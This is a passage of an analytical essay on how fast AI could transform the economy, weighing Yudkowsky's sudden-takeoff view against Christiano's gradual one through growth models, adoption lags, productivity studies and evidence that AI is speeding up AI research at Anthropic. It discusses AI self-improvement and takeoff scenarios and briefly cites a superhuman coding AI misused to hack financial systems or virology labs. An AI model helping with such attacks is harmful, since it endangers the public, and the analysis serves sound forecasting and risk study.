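| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long-run outcome | Income 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Unlimited income before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

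Neither version looks like Yudkowsky's prediction. In the slow version, growth stays close to trend for decades, but no sudden jump follows. In the fast version, growth climbs over many years before it explodes. On such a smooth path, output would double over four years well before it first doubled in one year, so the fast version would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. A sharper jump would require the last weak links to be automated much more abruptly than Jones and Tonetti assume.

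The model's inputs are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how many of those tasks machines did in each decade. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the model's lower limit on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The results have also changed between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an early version in which output was 4% higher by 2040. In the fast scenario, the March 2026 draft has growth of 9.6% in 2040, and the version discussed in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) has 13%. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows for.

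Charles Jones is an author of both models, so they are not independent. Another of his papers, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), adds a point that supports Yudkowsky's case. Weak links delay the benefits of AI because production needs every link to improve, but they may bring the dangers sooner because breaking one link can do great damage. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an AI could be dangerous long before it made much difference to GDP.

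The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a much lower forecast in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affected tasks worth 5% of GDP and cut their cost by 15%, for example, the gain would be 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%. Acemoglu's own inputs imply that, over ten years, AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that does not come from added labour or capital.

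This estimate is low because Acemoglu expects AI to affect few tasks and to save a modest amount on each. It does not depend on cost disease. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs in 2024 and got 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times as much. Acemoglu's figure therefore supports flat growth only if AI remains fairly limited. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects growth to be flat even though AI becomes extremely capable.

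### Housing, health care and Shulman's claim

In the United States, health care made up about 18% of GDP in 2024 and housing about 16%, together roughly a third of output. Most of the housing share is rent, including the rent that statisticians estimate for homeowners.

Cost disease only partly explains why health care makes up so much of the economy. Trammell said on the Epoch AI podcast that societies spend a larger share of their income on medicine as they get richer. If AI raised incomes, health care's share could therefore grow even if its relative price did not. He also said that health care's share of US GDP had fallen a little in recent years, so the increase is not inevitable.

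Housing would respond slowly even if the law changed completely. Most of its output is the use of homes that already exist, and the United States adds only about 1% to that stock each year, so doubling construction would raise annual growth in housing services by about 1 percentage point.

Total output would grow slowly if housing and health care did not grow while AI raised output everywhere else. If the elasticity of substitution between these two sectors and the rest of the economy were 0.5, the rest would have to roughly quadruple for total output to double. If it were 0.3, total output would rise by at most 59%, even if AI made all other goods and services unlimited.

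Shulman claimed that a large supply of very persuasive chatbots could more than double GDP. The industries he thought were fairly open to AI make up just under 30% of US GDP, close to the share in the worked example. This figure uses the top of his rough ranges, leaves out construction and ignores overlaps. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited output from those industries alone would add only 43% to GDP. They could double GDP with an elasticity of 1 if AI raised their output tenfold.

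Shulman also expected AI to help people outside those industries, including doctors and manual workers. Suppose AI raised the open industries' output tenfold and all of health care's fourfold, which is generous because much of health care is physical work. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output would rise by 68%, a very large gain but less than a doubling.

The example also assumed that workers stayed in their old jobs. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, automation frees people to work on the tasks that remain. If the open 30% of the economy no longer needed workers and they all moved to the other sectors, those sectors would have up to 43% more labour. If output there rose by the same proportion, and output in the open sectors became unlimited, total output would rise by a factor of 1.43 × 1.43 = 2.04.

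Shulman's claim is therefore possible despite cost disease, but it needs either a fairly high elasticity or a large movement of workers into the slow sectors. Extra workers would help least in housing and medicine, where permits limit the number of homes, and training and licences limit the number of doctors. They could help more in child care, repairs or catering. A doubling looks like the optimistic end of what AI could do in the open industries, and a gain of a third to two-thirds seems easier to defend. Even that gain would be very noticeable if it came within a decade.

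### Where explosive growth would begin

Much of this arithmetic does not apply to Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky. He listed things AI could help make, from chips to power lines, and everything on the list helps produce something else. A robot can help build more robots, and a power line can supply another chip factory. A new house makes its residents better off but does little to increase next year's output, though Christiano did not spell out this contrast.

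GDP counts new machines and buildings as final goods, so a boom in them raises GDP even if households consume no more than before. Suppose a group of industries making chips, robots and energy equipment starts at 2% of GDP and doubles its output every year by reinvesting it, while its products keep their value and the rest of the economy does not grow. Total growth is 2% in the first year, 4% in the second, 7.5% in the third and 25% in the fifth. Total output doubles in the four years between the end of the second year and the end of the sixth, without having doubled in any single year before that.

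The fast sector's share of the economy rises in this example, whereas cost disease makes it fall. Christiano expected such a rise. He told Yudkowsky that Google was already about 1% of the US economy, and that Google and similar companies would reach 10–20% in his scenario. But he guessed that steel production would stay the same or even fall, as manufacturers put their new capacity into computers.

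The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the products keep their value. Investors will pay for twice as many chips each year only if they expect the chips to earn enough. If the price of computing falls as fast as the quantity rises, the sector's share of GDP does not grow. This is roughly what happened to computers after 2000, when their share of business income fell. Chip factories also need land, electricity and skilled workers, any of which could become a bottleneck.

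Demand for chips could keep up if AI did work that employers now pay people to do, since wages are about two-thirds of GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu built a simple model in which an AI system can replace a worker and investors can build as many of these systems as they can afford. They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. Their model produces such growth without technological progress if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* here is the share of income that the economy saves and invests.

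Dividing the computing that a human brain may do in a year by the amount a dollar could buy in 2023 gives an estimated cost of about $15,000 per worker. At that price, an economy needs to save about 20% of its income, which is common in rich countries. If AI hardware and other capital wore out at around 30% a year, the economy would need to save about 40%, as some East Asian countries have done.

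The $15,000 covers computing but not a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu noted that an industrial robot cost around $100,000. Adding one for every AI worker would raise the cost far above the threshold at ordinary saving rates, though robots may become cheaper as companies make more of them. Office work could therefore expand quickly while construction and nursing held back total growth, which is again the problem of cost disease.

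Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They gave about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth would happen this century. They acknowledged that they had become more favourable to the idea than most economists seemed, and that regulation could be enough to prevent explosive growth.

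Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with Jones and Tonetti less about the mathematics than about whether AI will leave any essential tasks to people. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, growth also explodes once machines can do everything. Erdil and Besiroglu's result assumes AI that can replace people across most of the economy, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. Yudkowsky expected such a system to end ordinary economic life, so fast growth after it arrives would not contradict him. Christiano's view requires fast growth earlier, from AI that can do only part of the work. That growth would most plausibly start in the production of chips, robots and energy equipment, which can expand for some years without any improvement in housing or health care.

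## The delay between a new AI capability and its use in firms

A working AI system adds nothing to output until firms have bought it, fitted it into their work and sold something as a result. This adoption lag can last years, and Yudkowsky thought takeoff might come before it ended.

### From a working model to higher output

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four stages in the development and spread of AI. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to organisations, social norms and laws.

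When an insurance company buys access to a model that can assess claims, the purchase adds almost nothing to GDP, because the fee is a cost of producing insurance, as flour is a cost of producing bread. The company then has to connect the model to its policy records and payment system, decide what the model may see, and keep a log that an auditor would accept. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note for the US Federal Reserve, separates this one-off adjustment cost from the cost of running the model, which is fairly easy to observe. The price of computing has fallen steeply, but cheaper chips don't reduce the adjustment cost, which is also hard to observe.

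Next the company has to reorganise. If the model drafts a decision in a minute but a manager still reviews drafts only on Fridays, customers wait as long as before. Someone must decide which claims the model can settle alone and who is responsible for its mistakes. Staff also have to learn when to trust a draft, mostly by misjudging some.

Even then, output may not have risen. If claims staff save an hour a day but the company sells the same number of policies, the saved hour is idle time. National output rises when the company sells more, or when the workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

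Better AI could shorten some of these steps a lot. A model that writes good software can build its own connection to the payment system, and a more reliable model needs less checking. Better AI seems less likely to speed up an argument between two departments about which one loses staff.

### Why measured productivity can fall first

A firm that adopts a major technology may look less productive in official figures while it reorganises. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) attributes this to the many investments the firm has to make that statisticians mostly don't count, such as new business processes, training and managerial experience.

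Economists calculate total factor productivity as a remainder:

growth in total factor productivity = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year, and ten of them then spend a year redesigning how the firm works. That year the firm produces $9 million of goods with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If statisticians counted the new design as an asset worth $1 million, they would record no fall. The next year all 100 employees go back to production, and the new design raises output to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22%, although the firm produces only 10% more than it did before the redesign. Part of that 10% is the return on an investment that the statisticians did not count.

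The error is therefore negative at first and positive later, which gives the J shape. It disappears in the long run, once uncounted investment and the stock of uncounted assets have both stabilized, even if firms keep making such investments.

Electricity is the standard historical case. The first central power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and did not reach half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to factory layout. Owners had built their factories around one steam engine that turned long shafts and belts, and at first many simply replaced the engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building.

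Computers followed a similar path. In 1987, roughly two decades into the computer era, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms' stock market values to estimate the hidden investment. If a firm's market value rose by more than its recorded investment, they attributed the difference to assets that its accounts left out. After adding these assets, they put US total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software accounted for more of the gap than hardware. The effect of AI was small but growing.

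High share prices can also reflect monopoly power or excessive optimism, so these estimates may be too large. Taken at face value, they imply that the gap widened by about 4% between 2004 and 2017, so official figures understated growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year. A J-curve of that size could hide the early effects of AI, but 10% economic growth would still show up in the official figures.

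### Christiano and Yudkowsky on deployment

Christiano's essay responds to the objection about delay by arguing that deployment will speed up continuously. Current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, so AI of intermediate capability will take an intermediate time. In their first night's exchange, Yudkowsky replied that much of the lag came from slow adoption, regulation and "bureaucratic sclerosis across companies and countries". On this account, better models would face the same delays until they were capable enough to bypass these obstacles.

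Yudkowsky also thought the doubling test required someone to build another AI five years before the decisive system, one general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to improve itself. This AI would have to win mass adoption in one year and then double world output in four. He asked what kind of AI that would be, and why nobody would build the full version during those five years. In his view, nothing prevented a rival company from finding a more general design while the first was still spreading. He could imagine a firm making a lot of money by selling superhuman translation for six months, but not doubling world output that way.

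That sketch is less damaging than it looks, because it relies on a single system to do everything. In Christiano's picture, many systems arrive in succession, each somewhat more useful and easier to install than the last, and their combined effect could double output. But Christiano accepted that slow adoption could hide progress. When the two men tried to set up a bet on the revenue of OpenAI's Codex, he noted that many programmers would have to adopt it, which could slow revenue growth even if Codex's abilities jumped.

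A simple timeline shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *T* be the time between the arrival of a useful system and takeoff, and let *L* be the adoption lag, defined here as the time in which use grows from 1% to 50% of its eventual level. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If use follows the standard curve of that shape, the share of eventual use reached by takeoff is

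1 / (1 + 99^(1 − *T*/*L*))

The result depends only on the ratio of *T* to *L*. The table assumes that the gain is proportional to use and that full use would add 37% to output, as in the earlier example where AI multiplied output tenfold in 30% of the economy.

| Time until takeoff | Adoption lag | Share of eventual use at takeoff | Output above trend at takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 years | 3% | 1% |
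| 4 years | 8 years | 9% | 3% |
| 8 years | 8 years | 50% | 18.5% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 50% | 18.5% |
| 2 years | 1 year | 99% | 37% |

With two years left and an eight-year lag, output ends up about 1% above trend, which is within the normal variation of GDP. Yudkowsky's prediction would hold even though the system could have made everyone much richer. When the time left equals the lag, half the gain, or 18.5%, arrives. This adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth if spread over eight years and almost 9 if spread over two, so the gain is easier to see over a shorter period.

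Christiano in effect argues that *L* is not fixed. A system that appears one year before takeoff reaches only 2% of its eventual use if *L* stays at eight years, but half if firms can by then install a new system in a year. For his argument to hold, adoption lags must therefore fall about as fast as the time remaining before takeoff. Continuity alone does not guarantee this. As he said, there may well be an AI with an intermediate lag, but it could arrive too late to be widely used before takeoff.

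### How far AI had spread by late 2026

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In September 2023, 3.7% had, according to Bonney and colleagues' *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024). By late 2026 the share was about a quarter overall and above 60% among computing and publishing firms, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Part of the increase comes from the Bureau broadening its question in late 2025, from AI use in producing goods and services to AI use in any business function.

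Soto and colleagues found that larger firms generally report more AI use than smaller ones. The headline share of firms using AI gives every firm equal weight regardless of size, so more than a quarter of employees probably work for a firm that uses AI.

If the share of firms using AI kept following the curve in the timeline, its rise from 3.7% to 25% in a little over three years would imply a lag of roughly seven years between 1% and 50% adoption. This estimate assumes that every firm will eventually use AI, and it may be too short because the broader question makes adoption look faster than it was. With a seven-year lag, a new kind of system that arrived two years before takeoff would have reached about 4% of its eventual use by the time takeoff began.

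Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms have. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of people in the United States and 37% of workers used generative AI in August 2025. About two years after ChatGPT's release, Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concluded that people were adopting AI faster than they had adopted most technologies in history.

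Many workers who have used AI don't rely on it. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from 21% in 2023, but only 16% used it daily. Hours of use better indicate the possible effect on output. Narayanan's lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI had doubled people's speed during those hours, it would have raised their total output by at most 3.5%.

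Executives describe a similar pattern in their own firms. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI. This is far above the Census figure, so estimates of adoption depend heavily on the sample and the question. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than 80% of firms reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

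Baslandze, Edwards, Graham and colleagues also surveyed corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). They found that executives perceived larger productivity gains than their firms' revenue and staffing implied, and thought the likely reason was a delay before the gains reached revenue. This fits the last step of the insurance example, though executives may also have overestimated the gains.

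In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share was flat. But real gains may not show up in profits, because when all the firms in an industry adopt the same tool, competition passes much of the benefit on to customers as lower prices. Yudkowsky worried about this in 2021, when he pointed out that competing sellers of programming AI might earn much less than the value they created.

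### What controlled studies of single tasks found

Researchers who measure particular tasks often find large gains. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, giving it to different groups at different times. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

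*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports randomised trials that Cui and colleagues ran with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a plausible range from about 6% to 46%. A completed task is roughly a finished change to the company's code, which may or may not matter to a customer.

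METR, a research group that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

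This was a small study of developers working on code they already knew, where an assistant can help least. Their mistaken belief that the assistant sped them up may matter more than the slowdown. If skilled developers can make this mistake about their own work, an executive's estimate of the effect on a whole company deserves a lot of caution.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first study now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered the estimated savings unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks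 for the same reason. The tasks that would have shown the largest savings were therefore the most likely to be missing.

Newer systems have overtaken the tools tested in all these trials. Soto and colleagues cite METR's measure of the longest software tasks an AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. As of mid-2026, this length was doubling every several months. An agent that does a day's programming on its own changes the job more than an assistant that suggests the next few lines. When a trial takes a year to run and publish, people will usually have stopped using the tools it tested by the time the results appear.

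### Why the gains shrink at the level of the firm

A 26% productivity gain on one task becomes a much smaller gain across a company. Suppose programmers spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI lets them write 26% more per hour. The same code then takes 21% less time, which frees about 6% of their working week. If programmers account for a tenth of the firm's wages, the saving is about 0.6% of the wage bill.

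Soto and colleagues note that a 10% improvement on one task need not produce a proportional gain for the firm if the bottleneck is elsewhere. Faster coding, for example, can just lengthen the queue of changes waiting for review. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think this is typical because earlier software has already sped up much of the work that computers do well, and what remains slow tends to be slow because of regulation or other outside constraints. In some fields, competition cancels out the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, society benefits very little even though the lawyers have become more productive.

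Statistics can also miss some of the firm's gains. In many services, statisticians infer output from revenue, so a fall in prices can look like a fall in output unless they adjust for it correctly.

But the shrinkage is not permanent, and the history of electricity is a reason not to simply extrapolate from these trials. An experiment that adds AI to an existing job measures the gain before anyone has redesigned the work, much like replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor and changing nothing else. A company built around AI agents could gain far more than 0.6%. New companies can start that way without persuading anyone to change, but they still need time to win customers from established firms.

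### Slow diffusion without a sudden takeoff

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with most of what Yudkowsky says about delay but disagree with him about what comes next. They expect AI's effects on the economy to arrive over decades, as those of electricity, computing and the internet did. In their guide they write that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so they were puzzled when readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 model took its release as support for their view.

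Their main evidence is that deployment differs from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but this reveals little about how many use it, for how long and for what. Many people cite ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months as proof of rapid adoption, but a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. In one survey, a majority of US doctors said they used AI, but that included dictating notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

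Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no level of capability would bring sudden economic effects, because developers would still have to build products for each industry, and firms would still have to train workers and reorganise. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, and was extraordinary because it lasted for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AGI might eventually lead to growth of 10% a year, but think it is far from clear how. AI agents that were "drop-in replacements" for workers would let firms skip most of the steps in the insurance example, but they are very sceptical that agents will fill that role.

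Slow diffusion alone cannot rule out Yudkowsky's takeoff, because he also assumes that diffusion is slow, and the decisive system in his account doesn't need customers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against such a takeoff on separate grounds. They say AI research is limited by computing power, money and the collection of real-world data, and that a cleverer design does not remove these limits. They also distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and hold that people can decide how much power to give an AI however capable it becomes. They concede that they could be wrong about AI improving itself and that their whole thesis is more likely to fail if it does, so they want early warning systems for such improvement.

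*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their work, makes the related objection that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but this does not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Adoption figures could look much the same in the early years of a slow transformation and an abrupt one.

The length of the delay may depend on what each new system has to learn on the job. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate between Narayanan and Cotra, Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks in real organisations, which limits speed. Cotra asked what would happen if AI became better at transferring skills from areas where data is easy to collect. A travel-booking agent would then need less training on travel booking, and progress in AI alone would remove part of the delay.

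One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggests that a change to a product can increase the use of a new AI capability without users having to change their habits. For almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried them on any given day. GPT-5 then began choosing automatically when to use such a model, and use of these models rose dramatically.

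Firms that have already connected AI to their records can benefit in a similar way. Replacing one model with a better one may take days, so improvements in tasks they have already given to AI could reach output quickly. The seven-year estimate is probably too long for these upgrades, but it may be too short for work that the old model could not do, because firms have to reorganise again to give that work to AI. Christiano's intermediate delay is most plausible where AI gradually takes on more of a job that firms have already begun to give it, and programming is the clearest case.

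## AI that speeds up AI research without appearing in the statistics

AI companies can use a new model for their own research long before most other firms have adopted it. The model can start work on the developer's code as soon as its training ends, because the developer does not need to obtain a licence or persuade a customer. If the model helps to build a better successor, AI can improve quickly while most firms are still learning to use the previous version. Yudkowsky expected the decisive progress to happen inside laboratories, and this internal use is the most plausible way for that to occur.

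### How models help to build models

Researchers improve AI in rounds. They think of a change to the training data or the algorithm, write the code, test the change on a small model, and use the result to decide whether to include it in the next large model. AI can now do part of the work at each stage. A successful change gives their company a stronger model from the same chips, and the stronger model does more of the work in the next round.

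Davidson's summary of his takeoff model for Open Philanthropy describes progress in terms of "effective compute":

effective compute = quality of software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Better software counts as extra computing power because it gets more out of each calculation. In Davidson's illustration, one calculation with 2025 software might do as much as ten with 2020 software. Davidson used the model to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The best-guess inputs gave about 12 years with human researchers alone, and about 5 years when AI also helped with research and the wider economy.

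### Christiano's doubling sequence

In his conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano described a toy version of this loop. AI's output doubles every year for four years while people do the research. Then AI-driven research becomes faster than human research was, and the next two doublings take six months and then three months. "Output" here means what AI systems produce, which could be almost entirely more AI research.

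AI's output grows 16-fold in the first four years, then reaches 32 times its starting level six months later and 64 times three months after that. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, an unlimited number would fit into the fifth year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. World output growing at 3% a year would rise by 16% in those five years.

Each discovery can make the next one harder to find, so the doublings don't necessarily get shorter. Suppose AI does all the research and the percentage growth rate of its output, *A*, is proportional to *A*^*p*. Each doubling then takes 2^(−*p*) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter only if *p* is positive.

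| Value of *p* | Months for successive doublings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |
| 0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| −0.5 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17 |

Christiano's sequence matches the top row, where discoveries don't get harder. In the bottom row, their difficulty grows faster than AI improves, so the loop produces one burst of progress and then slows.

Christiano did not think the toy version was realistic. It treats AI and people as substitutes, but he expected them to work faster together than AI would alone, which would make the handover more gradual. In the most extreme takeoff he found plausible, AI would substitute perfectly for people, and earlier AI would have had no physical economic impact. Software would improve explosively first, and the physical effects would follow. He called this view "kind of unlikely but at least coherent". It is very close to Yudkowsky's prediction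 of flat growth, which Christiano accepted was possible but thought less likely than Yudkowsky did.

They agreed more about where AI would be used. Christiano thought developers would very likely use AI mostly to improve hardware and software. Cotra noted that Google already used machine learning to divide work among its AI chips, and that nobody had stopped it. Yudkowsky thought that use would soon reach its limit, but that a much better version of Codex could help in many more places.

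### Why a developer might hold back its best model

A chip can't serve customers and run experiments at the same time. When chips are scarce, a company has to compare the revenue from serving a model with the value of using it to build the next one. If the model speeds up research a lot, using it for research may be worth more.

Selling a model also helps competitors, who can test it and train their own systems on its answers. Even publishing measurements can help them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the company's internal figures would give rivals a clearer picture of where it stood.

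Developers also have reason to sell their best models, because sales pay for chips and a company that withholds its best model for long will lose customers to one that doesn't. Most will probably use each model internally for some months before they sell it or something like it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that an estimate of Anthropic's speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old pace when recent internal models were added. Someone who saw only the public models could have concluded there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

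### How GDP records research

Statisticians count research and software as investment because firms expect to use the results for years. Research and software that a firm produces for its own use have no sale price, so the US Bureau of Economic Analysis generally values them at what they cost to produce, including staff pay, purchased services and wear on equipment, according to its handbook on the national accounts.

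Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion on research in a year and makes 100 useful discoveries. The next year it spends the same amount but, with the help of AI, makes 200. Recorded investment is still $10 billion, although 200 discoveries would have cost $20 billion at the earlier rate. If the laboratory instead used AI to make 100 discoveries for $5 billion, recorded investment would fall by half even though research had not slowed. Adjusting for inflation does little to correct this, because the price index for research mainly follows the cost of inputs such as pay.

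| What happens | What GDP records |
|---|---|
| The laboratory buys chips | Investment in equipment, offset by imports if the chips come from abroad |
| It builds a data centre | Investment in structures |
| It pays its researchers | Part of the cost of research, so part of investment |
| AI doubles the discoveries from the same spending | Nothing at the time |
| It sells a better model to households | Consumer spending |
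| It sells a better model to firms | Mostly a cost to those firms, which adds to GDP only if they produce more |

But the missing $10 billion is only about 0.03% of US GDP. If ten laboratories of that size doubled their discoveries, valuing the results properly would raise GDP just once, by 0.3%. The rule can therefore hide a doubling in the pace of AI research, but not an economic boom. Faster research leaves growth flat mainly because a research programme is small compared with the economy, and its results raise output only when people use them.

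Chips and buildings are harder to overlook, and data-centre construction already shows up in US growth figures. How much AI progress goes unmeasured therefore depends on how much of it comes from software. Yudkowsky guessed that doubling the world's hardware would advance AI by about three months, and Christiano guessed about a year. If Yudkowsky is right, developers can make great progress without buying much that statisticians would notice. He conceded that chip production might quadruple from 2.5% of world GDP, raising world GDP by roughly 10%, and said this would start to look like part of a takeoff.

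### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

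The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned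 to the tests than other companies' models.

Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

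Outsiders can check only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic. The result surprised some well-informed people; Mowshowitz noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Progress on test scores can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of its four measures, around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Progress stayed linear on the fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their recent training at that kind of task. METR's restriction to well-specified tasks therefore matters, because those are the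 easiest tasks for developers to train for.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

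In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

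In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

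The filing is stronger evidence than a blog post because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, but it mainly records an expectation. The observed doubling depends on METR's estimate, and values well below two remain possible.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the loss is *L* in natural logarithms, the model gives the correct next piece a typical probability of e^(−*L*). The table uses loss figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and assumes they are in natural logarithms, as is standard.

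| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

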